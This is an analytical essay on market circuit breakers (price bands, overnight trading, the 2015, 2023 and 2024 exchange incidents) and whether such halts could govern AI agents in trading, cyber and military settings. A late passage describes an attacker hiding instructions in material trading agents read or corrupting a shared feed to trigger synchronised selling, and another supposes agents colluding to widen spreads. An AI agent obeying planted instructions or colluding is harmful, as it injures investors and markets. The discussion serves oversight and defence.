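SPY can fall 20% from its reference price overnight, while the E-mini stops at its 7% limit. If terrible news at midnight pushes the E-mini to its limit, people who still want to sell can move to SPY, much as sellers moved from futures to shares in October 1989. Overnight order books are thin, so a rush of selling could push SPY down a long way. Trading in SPY would then stop only if staff at NYSE Arca, its listing exchange, decided to halt it. That halt would last until 4:00 a.m. and leave sellers with hardly anywhere to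 sell. The E-mini's fixed limit and the discretionary halt in SPY would need the kind of coordination that staff arranged by conference call in March 2020.

The rule for a 20% fall also needs attention, because it closes the market only for the rest of the trading day, and Griffiths pointed out that a new trading day now starts at 9:00 p.m. Unless the exchanges changed the rule, a market that closed in panic at 3:00 p.m. could reopen six hours later with few people trading. More than half of those polled wanted to wait for the next morning's opening auction.

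### The first session

According to Reuters' *US stocks begin 23-hour trading in new era for Wall Street* (2026), shares were broadly lower early in the new session but picked up, and S&P 500 futures were down 0.1%. Nvidia edged down, having slumped on Friday after announcing that it would file its quarterly report late. Friday's slump had a public explanation, so it was an easy case for anyone deciding whether to halt trading.

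Overnight trading is still small. It made up about 0.8% of the value of American share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (Randall, 2026). The gap between bids and offers for S&P 500 shares is about three times as wide as in the daytime. The exchanges accept only limit orders at night, so a careless seller cannot run through the whole order book with a market order. This should prevent some of the worst trades before anyone has to judge them.

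In the filing, the exchanges called the present arrangement a first phase. They expect to replace it in 2027 with bands that move when a price stays at the limit, and they may also narrow the percentages. A share that fell to $40 on bad news could then keep falling in steps without anyone having to approve it. Before they propose the change, the exchanges plan to study how often listing exchanges called halts overnight, and why.

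## Whether a fixed trigger can tell a fault from news

When a share collapses overnight, exchange staff can look for the reason. The daytime price band is based only on prices, so it can be wrong in two ways.

### False alarms and misses

A fixed trigger can raise a false alarm by halting a share whose price is moving for a good reason, or miss a fault that moves the price too little to reach the band.

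If a share has a reference price of $25 and a 5% band, nobody can sell it below $23.75. If the company loses a big contract and the share is now worth $23, the band delays sellers for no benefit. If a faulty program sells until the price reaches $24, the band does nothing, and anyone who sold at that price has lost a dollar a share. Much of Knight Capital's trading in 2012 likewise moved prices too little to trigger the pause rule of the time.

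A 3% band would have stopped the program at $24.25. It would also stop any share that drops 4% on poor results, which happens far more often. A 10% band would leave that share alone but let the program sell down to $22.50. Changing the width reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires information besides the price.

Price bands were once twice as wide for the first fifteen minutes of trading and narrowed at 9:45, which created something close to a daily experiment on this question. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) counted pauses between May and August 2014. The five minutes from 9:45 contained 36% of all pauses in Tier 2 securities and 19% of those in Tier 1, although they make up little more than 1% of the trading day. Companies do not release a burst of news at 9:45, so many of those pauses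 must have come from quotes that were inside the band at 9:44 and outside it a minute later.

In October 2023 the exchanges asked to narrow the bands on more than 2,000 ETFs and similar funds from 10% to 5%. They argued that these funds were less volatile than large companies' shares, and that prices usually recovered after the trades a narrower band would have blocked. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejected the request, partly because the exchanges had measured recovery by comparing each trade's price with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer some minutes later. Suppose the bid is $9 and the offer $11, and somebody sells at $9. If neither quote changes, the midpoint is still $10, so this method counts the price as having recovered even though the market hasn't moved.

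The exchanges then compared midpoints with midpoints, and one measure of recovery dropped from 74% to 52%, which the SEC called "little better than chance". Their other measures, including one taken ten minutes after the trade, stayed above 60%. But about 20 heavily traded funds accounted for 80% of the group's share volume, so the averages are weak evidence about the rest. A fund that trades once an hour can jump several per cent at its next trade because the price reflects an hour's news all at once, and a narrow band would block that trade. BlackRock and other supporters of the change answered that a wide band leaves investors in a thin market exposed to prices up to 10% from the reference price. The SEC refused the change, which left that risk in place.

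### The record for 2025

The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, 29% more than the year before, and 10,763 trading pauses, up 22%.

| Time of day | Limit states | Pauses | Limit states that ended in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. | 15,111 | 1,823 | 12.1% |
| 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 79,314 | 8,577 | 10.8% |
| Last 25 minutes | 2,770 | 363 | 13.1% |
| Whole day | 97,195 | 10,763 | 11.1% |

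Pauses were about five times as common per minute in the first 15 minutes of the day as in the rest of it. They were also concentrated in smaller companies. Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities and about 65% of the pauses. The 268 or so shares priced below 75 cents had about seven pauses a day in total, while the thousand largest companies together had one every two or three days. ETFs and similar products made up 38% of all securities and had fewer than two pauses a day.

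The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its figures neither support nor refute that conclusion, because they do not separate pauses that followed a fault from those that followed news or a shortage of orders. The 10,763 pauses in one year may have stopped thousands of bad trades or interrupted thousands of good ones.

Moise and Flaherty came closest to separating faults from news. They compared the last price before a pause with the price a minute or so after trading resumed. If the two were within 5% of each other for a Tier 1 security, or 10% for Tier 2, they counted a reversal and attributed the pause to a temporary lack of orders. If the price had moved further, they counted it as a response to real news. In mid-2014, 87% of Tier 1 pauses were reversals, but there were only about 16 of these pauses in total. In Tier 2, 46% were reversals and 1% looked like news. The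 other 53% were in shares that had barely been trading, and Moise and Flaherty left them unclassified.

Their test probably attributes too few pauses to news. Suppose a share falls from $100 to its band at $95 because the company has lost a customer, and after the pause it trades at $92. That is a lasting 8% loss, but the test records a reversal because $92 is within 5% of $95, the last price before the pause. The exchanges' own explanations are no more reliable. They attributed about four in five pauses to a "liquidity gap", a phrase each exchange used differently.

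### How many pauses follow a fault

Nobody has published the share of pauses that follow a fault, but we can estimate roughly how common faults would have to be for that share to be large. In 2025 the plan covered about 10,770 securities on 250 trading days, or about 2.7 million security-days. The table below uses the actual number of pauses, but the fault frequency and the 90% rate at which the band catches faults are assumptions.

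| Assumed faults per 10,000 security-days | Faults in the year | Faults that lead to a pause | Share of the year's 10,763 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 243 | 2% |
| 5 | 1,350 | 1,215 | 11% |
| 10 | 2,700 | 2,430 | 23% |

Even in the bottom row, more than three quarters of pauses are unrelated to any fault. In the top row, the band pauses a healthy security on only about 0.4% of days, but there are 10,000 times as many healthy days as faulty ones. Real events suggest that the top row is more realistic. An NYSE failure in January 2023 that affected most of the shares it lists led to 84 pauses, equal to less than 1% of the 2025 total.

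Suppose narrower bands raised the catch rate from 90% to 95% and doubled the number of other pauses. In the top row, exchanges would catch 13 or 14 more faults a year and pause trading in healthy securities about 10,500 more times.

Defenders of the bands can accept these figures because the plan's designers also intended the pauses for shares whose value really had changed. The pauses take up little trading time on average. At five minutes each, those in 2025 add up to about 900 hours, or 0.005% of the 17.5 million hours for which all those securities could have traded. A trigger that is usually wrong can still be worth having if each pause is short.

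This defence is weak because pauses are unevenly spread through the year. When hundreds happen together, each one removes a price that people need to value something else.

### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the E-mini fell by its overnight limit of 5% and stopped trading five minutes before the New York opening. According to the SEC staff's study, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In the first fifteen minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below Friday's close.

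Exchanges paused individual securities 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,058 of those pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, and 220 in other securities. Four in five exchange-traded products had no pause.

As in 2010, many of the prices that market makers use to value funds were missing or doubtful. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. The rest were trading elsewhere, but in thin markets. Each trading pause in a fund's holding removed another price. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in a speech reported by Markets Media that a fund's price can drift well away from the value of its holdings when market makers can't value them reliably or step back from trading. In the opening minutes, the orders waiting near the best prices in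 these funds were more than 90% below normal, so ordinary sales moved prices a long way.

WisdomTree, which issues ETFs, argued that repeated pauses kept traders from agreeing on what the underlying shares were worth, and that the wide spreads on funds reflected this uncertainty. The company had an interest in showing that its products were sound, and its account doesn't explain why a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although Nasdaq opened all its shares on time. Late openings and pauses probably made the problem worse without fully explaining it.

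The morning combined news with malfunction, which is the hardest case for a fixed trigger. SPY closed 4.2% down, so a good part of the fall was a real change in value, but the deepest losses in many shares and funds reversed within minutes. A pause in one of those funds was justified for the part of the fall caused by malfunction, but was a nuisance for the part caused by news.

The trigger also missed some serious falls. Six of the 41 largest companies traded more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, but only one of them had a pause. This is probably because the reference price restarts from the day's opening trade. If a share opens 10% down, that fall doesn't count toward its band, and for the next few minutes the reference average includes only the new, lower trades.

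The market-wide breaker also failed to trip when SPY fell past the 7% trigger, because the official index, which counts an unopened share at its previous close, was never down more than 5.2%. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, since SPY recovered to its opening level within ten minutes, less time than the halt would have lasted.

Two amendments to the LULD plan followed. The first addressed a problem the exchanges had already identified in May 2015. If a share had no opening trade, its first reference price was the midpoint of the opening bid and offer. For a little-traded fund worth $48, with a bid of $10 and an offer of $50, that gave a reference price of $30. The 20% band then used for such funds at the opening had an upper limit of $36, so trades near the fund's actual value fell outside it. From 2016 the plan used the previous day's closing price instead.

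The other amendment was the direct response to 24 August. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) records that the exchanges aimed to reduce repeated pauses in the same security.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listing exchange has not reopened a share ten minutes into the pause | Other venues may start trading it | They must wait, unless the listing exchange reports a technical fault |
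| Trading after a pause with no price bands in force | Possible | Forbidden |
| Reference price if the reopening fails | The one in force before the pause | The band at which the share was stuck |

The last change matters because the old reference price could be far above the market, and bands around it would soon have restricted the share's price again. The exchanges also agreed on a common reopening auction. The NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* explains that if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within set limits, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits. A price that has moved on real news can therefore reach its new level in a few steps.

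Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, supported the amendment. The institute warned that the price bands and the rules on cancelling trades would still use different percentages, so a trade inside the bands could be cancelled. The exchanges later settled this by letting trades inside the bands stand.

### Faults in the trigger's own data

A price band depends on an accurate reference price, and on 24 January 2023 the NYSE supplied wrong ones. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes what happened. The exchange settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

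The evening before, NYSE staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. Overnight the backup sent the public data feed quotes with a price and quantity of zero for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on the exchange. The main system treated any quote as a sign that a security had already had its opening auction, so at 9:30 it skipped the auctions for all 2,824 and went straight to continuous trading.

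The first trade in each security set its first reference price, and that trade now came from whatever orders were left in the book. In 84 securities that trade was far from the price elsewhere. Suppose a share worth $100 had its first trade at $80. A 5% band around that price would run from $76 to $84, blocking trades near the share's value. Buyers willing to pay $99 could bid no more than $84, and after 15 seconds the exchange would have to pause trading in the share.

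The staff's first check made matters worse. They correctly confirmed that bids and offers had stayed at the bands long enough to require the 84 pauses. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were operational, and two minutes later it told the SEC that a customer's orders were behind the pauses. It learned at 10:09 that auctions were missing, and at 10:53 it still did not know how many. The pauses did some good, though, because staff found the fault by investigating them, and the reopening auctions gave those 84 securities the fair start they had missed.

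Several different counts circulate for that morning:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Securities with no opening auction | 2,824 |
| Securities paused | 84 |
| Securities that fell 10% or more | 81 |
| Securities with cancelled trades | 251 |
| Trades cancelled | About 4,341 |

The last two figures come from an NYSE statement published by Markets Media, and they agree with the SEC, which counted more than 4,000 cancelled trades. At least 167 securities therefore had trades bad enough to cancel but no pause. Those trades took place just after 9:30, before any bands had reached the market, and one company's shares swung more than 27% within milliseconds. The NYSE paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses and agreed to a $9 million penalty. It now checks whether each auction has taken place.

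On 3 June 2024, when Berkshire Hathaway shares traded at $185, the fault was in the price bands themselves. In a statement published by The Stack, the operator of the data feed traced it to a new software release and said it had fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the old version. Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* quotes the exchange as saying that up to 40 symbols were paused as a result. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that these included Chipotle and Abbott Laboratories. Yet no band stopped the fall in Berkshire's shares from about $622,000, so the same release caused unwarranted pauses in some stocks and failed to stop the erroneous trades in Berkshire.

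The reopening caused a further problem, which Galik (2024) describes in a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*. Milan Galik runs Interactive Brokers, whose customers lost money that day, so he was not neutral. The NYSE halted Berkshire at about 9:50 and reopened it at 11:35:54. During the halt, it had not yet cancelled the bad trades, so the last published price was still about $185 when small investors placed market orders, presumably hoping to buy near that price. The shares reopened at $648,000, rose to $741,971 in 98 seconds and then dropped by more than $100,000 within seconds. They closed at $631,110.

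This halt gathered buyers who had been misled about the price, whereas in theory a halt brings buyers back by showing them what they will pay. The price bands then allowed the trades that followed. Berkshire's Class A shares are in Tier 2, so the bands were set 10% above and below the reference price, an average that after a reopening includes only the trades since. A trade at $741,971 was allowed once the reference price reached about $674,500, just 4% above the reopening price. A run of buyers could easily push it that far within a minute and a half.

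Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the high-priced trades. The exchanges replied that they had no power to, because the trades were inside the bands. Galik put the losses at tens of millions of dollars and suggested three changes:

- Let exchanges cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if a majority of them agree.
- Limit the band on shares above $10,000 to 5% or $25,000, whichever is less.
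- After a halt caused by an exchange's own fault, have an official set a fair price from the last orderly trade, and let it weigh heavily in the reference price for the first five to ten minutes.

Restoring the power to cancel trades would bring back the doubt that made buyers hold off in 2010. The narrower band would at first have stopped the rise at about $673,000, but it would also cause more false alarms, even if only in one company. The official's fair price is the best of the three options because it takes into account the one fact that could not be learned from prices, that the earlier fall was a technical fault, and people would have had nearly two hours to establish that.

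### Fast failures with no common halt

Some markets have suddenly collapsed or spiked with no shared rule to stop them, and these episodes give an idea of what happens when nobody halts trading.

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year United States Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and returned to its starting level between 9:33 and 9:45. The fall in yield meant a price rise of roughly 1.4%, which is very large for Treasuries in so short a time. Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC studied the episode and reported in July 2015 that they could find no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and the orders waiting in the market had thinned. The price turned without a halt at about 9:39, as some large sell orders became visible in the futures order book.

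Crypto exchanges had a much larger failure on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell about 14% from that day's high to its low, and many smaller tokens lost more than half their value, mostly within about an hour. Exchanges automatically sell a borrower's holdings once they no longer cover the loan, and those sales lowered prices enough to trigger more forced sales. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to stay at one dollar fell to about 65 cents while it traded close to a dollar elsewhere. The fall slowed once most of the forced sales were over and buyers returned. Smaller tokens rebounded sharply, but Bitcoin recovered only part of its loss.

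| | Treasury notes, 2014 | Crypto, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | About 1.4% up in price | Bitcoin down about 14%, many tokens down by more than half |
| Duration | 12 minutes, there and back | About an hour for the worst of it |
| What ended it | Sellers appeared at the higher price | Forced sales ran down and buyers returned |

Opponents of halts can fairly cite the Treasury case, since the market corrected itself in about the time that a pause and a reopening auction would have taken. The case also shows that a trigger designed for one market may not suit another. A 5% band copied from shares would not have been triggered, and a band narrow enough to respond to the event might have stopped trading on many days when the Federal Reserve surprised investors.

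The crypto case is a stronger example for supporters of automatic halts. The tariff threat was real news that justified lower prices, but the fall of a dollar token to 65 cents on one exchange was a local failure, and Binance later compensated customers who had lost money through it. A band around the average price across all exchanges would have blocked those trades while letting Bitcoin fall. That band would have needed a reference price that every exchange accepted. The two American data processors provide one for shares, but nobody does so for crypto.

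## Whether the model carries over to AI agents

Automatic halts are workable for American shares because of several advantages, including a common reference price. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human help, often work in settings without these advantages.

### What made a halt workable for shares

A share has one public price, and a sudden fall in it is a usable sign of trouble even when nobody knows the cause. Halting trading is also fairly safe, because shareholders keep their shares and the company carries on with its business.

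When a share's listing exchange declares a pause, every venue that trades the share must stop, and the SEC can hold all of them to that rule. In 2010, other venues did not have to stop when the NYSE slowed trading in a share.

After a halt, an auction restarts trading at a price that buyers and sellers have had time to consider. A halt is triggered only after the harm has begun, so it matters that some of the damage can be undone. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades in 2010, and the NYSE paid its members for losses after its failure in January 2023.

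The table sets these six conditions against three uses of AI agents:

| Condition | Trading on exchanges | Cyber operations | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number that signals trouble | Yes: price, or the agents' share of trading volume | No agreed number | Only a proposed measure of escalation |
| Safe stopped state | Mostly, though borrowers and hedgers stay exposed | Sometimes; a half-finished repair can leave a system down | Not for a side under attack |
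| A few venues through which everything passes | Yes for shares, less so for crypto | No | No |
| Legal power over them | Yes, within one country | Over developers and firms, but hardly over attackers | No authority over both sides |
| Procedure for restarting | Auction | Restore or rebuild the system, then check it | None agreed |
| Losses that can partly be undone | Yes, by cancelling trades or paying compensation | Damaged systems yes, stolen data no | Hardly any |

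### Agents that trade

An AI agent that trades American shares must already stay within the price bands and stop for the market-wide breaker, because both apply to every order, whoever or whatever sent it. Whether agents could do harm that those rules would miss is still an open question.

Few agents have much freedom yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports survey results that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. Of the financial firms that answered in full, some 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, concluded in November that agents still played a limited part in the most important functions. It also warned that many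 agents responding to the same information could speed up movements of money even if each one worked as intended.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, set out its thinking at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person approving everything agents do. Trading volumes support her view. Knight Capital's router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and a person taking ten seconds to approve each one would have needed 463 days without a break.

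Breeden said that research on simulated markets could explore whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. It could also explore whether agents' goals might include public policy objectives. She did not propose a trigger or a length of halt. The United States already halts its whole share market when prices fall 7%, so a new guardrail would help there only if it reacted to the agents' behaviour before prices fell that far. It could add more in markets that have no common halt.

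In February, the Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come mainly from banks, technology firms and universities, discussed whether AI trading is a new problem. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members asked how it differed from the algorithmic trading that markets have had for decades. Members pointed to its scale and to the fact that an AI model can give different answers to the same input. Another group thought failures could be correlated even among firms using different models, because the firms depend on the same services.

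Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in May 2024 that trading algorithms needed "internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch" (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech published as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

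A price band does not prevent collusion. Suppose several market-making agents learn to keep the spread on a share at 10 cents when competition would have narrowed it to 2 cents. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them again pays $100 for the round trip instead of $20, but every trade takes place well inside the band, so no automatic halt occurs. Investigators would have to detect the collusion from trading records.

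### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study herding by AI agents. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which large language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will test these models and simpler, rule-based managers under the same controlled conditions, and compare how each group interprets information, allocates money and responds to limits. They want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike.

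The project was still running in June 2026. The BIS poster *Project Logos* lists stress, amplification and possible interventions among its subjects and mentions a planned report. Breeden told British lawmakers in April that the Bank of England's testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which the Bank denied.

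Researchers could also use a simulated market to study the magnet effect. The American market-wide breaker has produced only four halts to study, but researchers could run the same simulated crash hundreds of times with a 7% trigger, a 10% trigger and no trigger. If the language models sold earlier whenever a trigger was near, that would be cleaner evidence about AI traders than any real market is likely to provide, though weaker evidence about people.

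### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage small investors' savings, and tests a circuit breaker designed for them. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses a mix of shares and cash, checks the risk every day and trades. Kohli built the underlying prices from the returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days. The agents' trades move those prices, and each further order has a smaller effect than the one before.

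Most clients' agents run on a few companies' models. Kohli used figures for September 2026 in which one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and calculated how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to:

Effective number = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here p is the share of each agent's view that comes from its client's own circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The share of the models' views common to all providers is c, set at 0.48 based on other research. H, a measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares and equals 0.66. The result is about 2.0, so millions of agents would hold opinions about as varied as those of two people. Splitting the market among very many small providers would raise the result only to 3.5.

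The market-wide selling, however, came from the agents' risk rules, not their shared opinions. An agent that rates one share highly usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same companies but take little money out of the market. Half of the agents in the standard version aim for a steady level of volatility. If an agent's target is 15% a year and the measured volatility of its shares doubles from 15% to 30%, it sells half of them. All these agents measure volatility in the same way, so they sell on much the same days. Three in ten agents follow another rule, which is to halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

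Kohli measured the harm as the fall that agents cause, beyond whatever the market would have done anyway, in the worst 1% of five-day periods:

| Share of the market that agents manage | Fall that agents cause, at least |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62% |
| 5% | 1.41% |
| 15% | 2.16% |

These falls are too small to trip a 7% breaker on their own, but they come on top of other selling. Agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this damage as conventional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, though this estimate is imprecise.

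Kohli's proposal is a "participation breaker". It limits how much agents may trade once their combined orders pass a threshold, and leaves everyone else alone. Suppose investors trade $500 billion of shares on a normal day. With a threshold of 20% and a cap of 10%, the rule would start when the agents' orders reached $100 billion and then hold them to $50 billion a day. Kohli tested it with agents managing 5% of the market:

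| Measure | Change in the fall agents cause | Days on which the breaker limits trading |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker with 10% threshold and 5% cap | −59% | 54.4% |
| Breaker with 20% threshold and 10% cap | −35% | 14.6% |
| Breaker with 30% threshold and 15% cap | −27% | 10.2% |
| Varied risk rules, no breaker | −52% | None |
| Trades spread over five days, no breaker | −24% | None |
| 20%/10% breaker, varied rules and slower trades together | −63% | 0.7% |
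| Ten equal model providers, no breaker | None | None |

The tightest breaker is active more than half the time, so it is hardly an emergency measure. Giving agents different risk settings helped nearly as much without stopping any of them. When Kohli combined varied settings and slower trades with a breaker, the breaker rarely triggered. Based on these results, a designer would first vary the agents' risk settings and slow their trades, and keep the breaker for the rare days when that is not enough.

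A 15-minute halt would do little about this kind of selling. When trading resumed, the agents would be using the same high measure of volatility and still have shares to sell. The halt could still help if it gave other investors time to buy.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents added. In the crash of 2020, when the 20 shares lost 39.7% from peak to trough, agents with 10% of the market deepened the loss by about 8.6 percentage points. With all three measures in place, the extra loss was about 2.5 points, with an uncertainty range of zero to about five. In the slower decline of 2008, agents made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were buying back before the market reached it.

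The simulation's agents follow formulas and are not language models, and it includes no clever traders who try to profit by anticipating the agents' sales. The share of the market that agents manage is an assumption. Each step is a day, so the model cannot show what happens in a collapse that takes seconds. The simulation is good evidence that shared risk rules deserve attention, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be.

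A participation breaker would also need information that nobody now collects across firms. Each platform would have to add up its clients' trades and report the total, with random noise added to hide what any one client did. In the simulation, the noisy totals worked as well as exact figures once they covered ten million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise set off the breaker on an extra 23 days in every hundred. Platforms would also have to label which orders came from agents. The Financial Policy Committee has raised the related problem that firms will need to know which system began a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

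### An attack on a shared model

Concentration among AI providers matters more if somebody tampers with a model. Kohli fed false bad news to the agents of a single provider for five days. The market fell by an extra 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when ten providers had equal shares.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this. An attacker hides instructions in material the agents read, or corrupts a data feed they all use, and times the attack for a day when the market is already weak. The agents then sell or withdraw their quotes together. In that analysis, the worst possible loss is limited only if somebody set a limit beforehand. The suggested limits are a cap on the agents' total orders, a kill switch for synchronised trading and a maximum position for each agent.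 All three resemble controls that share markets already apply to individual firms, but two would have to work across many firms.

### The analogy in AI safety

Writers on AI safety use the flash crash as a warning about what happens when many systems react to one another. (In AI safety, "circuit breakers" also refers to an unrelated method of training models not to produce harmful answers.) *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It lists feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other as one cause. The fund's selling algorithm was caught in a simple loop of this kind in 2010. Kohli cites later work by Ng, who classified the ways AI could cause a flash crash, and by Ross and colleagues, who found that leading models make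 correlated trading decisions and that the correlation increases as the models become more capable.

The analogy is strongest for feedback loops, because stopping every participant at once breaks the loop whatever started it. A halt is less useful against conflict, since the agents' goals will still be opposed when they resume, and it cannot stop collusion that does not trigger it.

Outside finance, agents' actions don't pass through an exchange, so some writers look for a substitute. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests payment systems, which could serve as "pragmatic, scalable, and reversible chokepoints" for controlling agents. An agent that cannot pay cannot buy computing power, hire people or order goods, and the block can be lifted if it was a mistake. This approach comes close to meeting the conditions on venues, legal power and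 restarting. But it would not stop an agent that does damage without spending money, for example by deleting files it already has access to.

The companies that run the models could also impose a halt. When an agent uses a model on its developer's servers, the developer can cut it off, much as an exchange can block one firm's orders. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Breeden said open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that people can get round the open models' safeguards. A halt that covered only the large developers would leave downloaded copies running.

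### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, agents look for weaknesses in software, either to exploit them or to repair them. A common halt would mainly stop the defenders, since attackers have no reason to obey it. A similar problem arose in October 1989, when futures trading stopped but stock trading continued. The problem is worse for cyber agents, because the futures and stock markets were at least both under American law.

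A halt that stopped defenders but not attackers could do a lot of harm, as Breeden's account of software patches shows. Attackers can study a patch to find the weakness it was meant to fix, then use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. If a halt stopped a bank's agents from installing patches for a day, attackers would have a day's advantage. But hurried patching can also do damage. Breeden gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update disrupted businesses in 2024.

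She was more interested in recovery than in halts. She asked whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main systems from empty machines. Another possibility was for one institution to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine's banks have arranged to do. These measures are the cyber equivalent of the reopening auction, and they would be useful with or without a halt.

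### Military escalation

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, makes the comparison with war most fully. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, and Hamilton has been both a soldier and a bond trader. They fear that AI systems on opposing sides could respond to each other so quickly that a skirmish becomes a war before commanders understand it. Keeping a person in charge may not help, because a commander who has minutes to answer a warning that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory may simply accept the AI's recommendation.

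One proposal is a "circuit breaker" that would temporarily pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and AI decision systems on all sides. An "escalation metric" would trigger it, combining factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Surveillance would continue during the pause so that commanders could see what was happening. Treaties would require every country to build the breaker into its systems. The proposed precedent is the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

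Their history is less reliable than their main point. They overstate the role of high-frequency trading programs in the 2010 crash by calling them the primary drivers, but the programs did speed up the fall, which is enough to support the comparison.

The proposal acknowledges the hardest difficulty, which is that an exchange can stop every trader but nobody has that control over a battlefield. Escalation would also be difficult to measure, because share prices are public, while armies hide the number and position of their troops and have good reason to lie about them. Inspectors can spend days checking a chemical store, but a circuit breaker would have to act within seconds on unverified figures.

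A pause could also reward the side that attacks first. If it began once 4,000 troops were fighting, an attacker could take a town with 3,900 and then send in another 100 to stop the fighting while it held the town. Both sides would know the threshold and want to make their gains before reaching it, which is the magnet effect with much higher stakes. Brown, Gould and Hamilton answer that the metric could account for subtler aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. But somebody would then have to judge what is proportionate during the minutes the breaker was supposed to cover. They think avoiding a wider war is worth the short-term defeats that defenders might suffer, though a government that had just lost a town might disagree.

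A country could adopt a narrower version alone by limiting its own AI systems until a commander approves the next step. This would meet the condition of legal power, because armies already have a chain of command. But any delay would put only that country at a disadvantage, and the other side's systems could keep escalating. The writers suggest that the Pentagon's AI office test breakers in simulations first, which seems right.

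### What the trigger would measure

A price works as a trigger partly because it measures the harm itself. If a share falls 10%, its holders are 10% poorer, at least for the moment. The obvious numbers to watch for an AI agent, such as the messages it sends or the files it deletes, measure activity. A limit of 1,000 deletions an hour would stop an agent from harmlessly clearing out 50,000 temporary files, but would let it delete a single customer database, which may ruin a company. Trading agents are easier to deal with because their orders all affect the same prices, so a total like Kohli's can serve as a warning.

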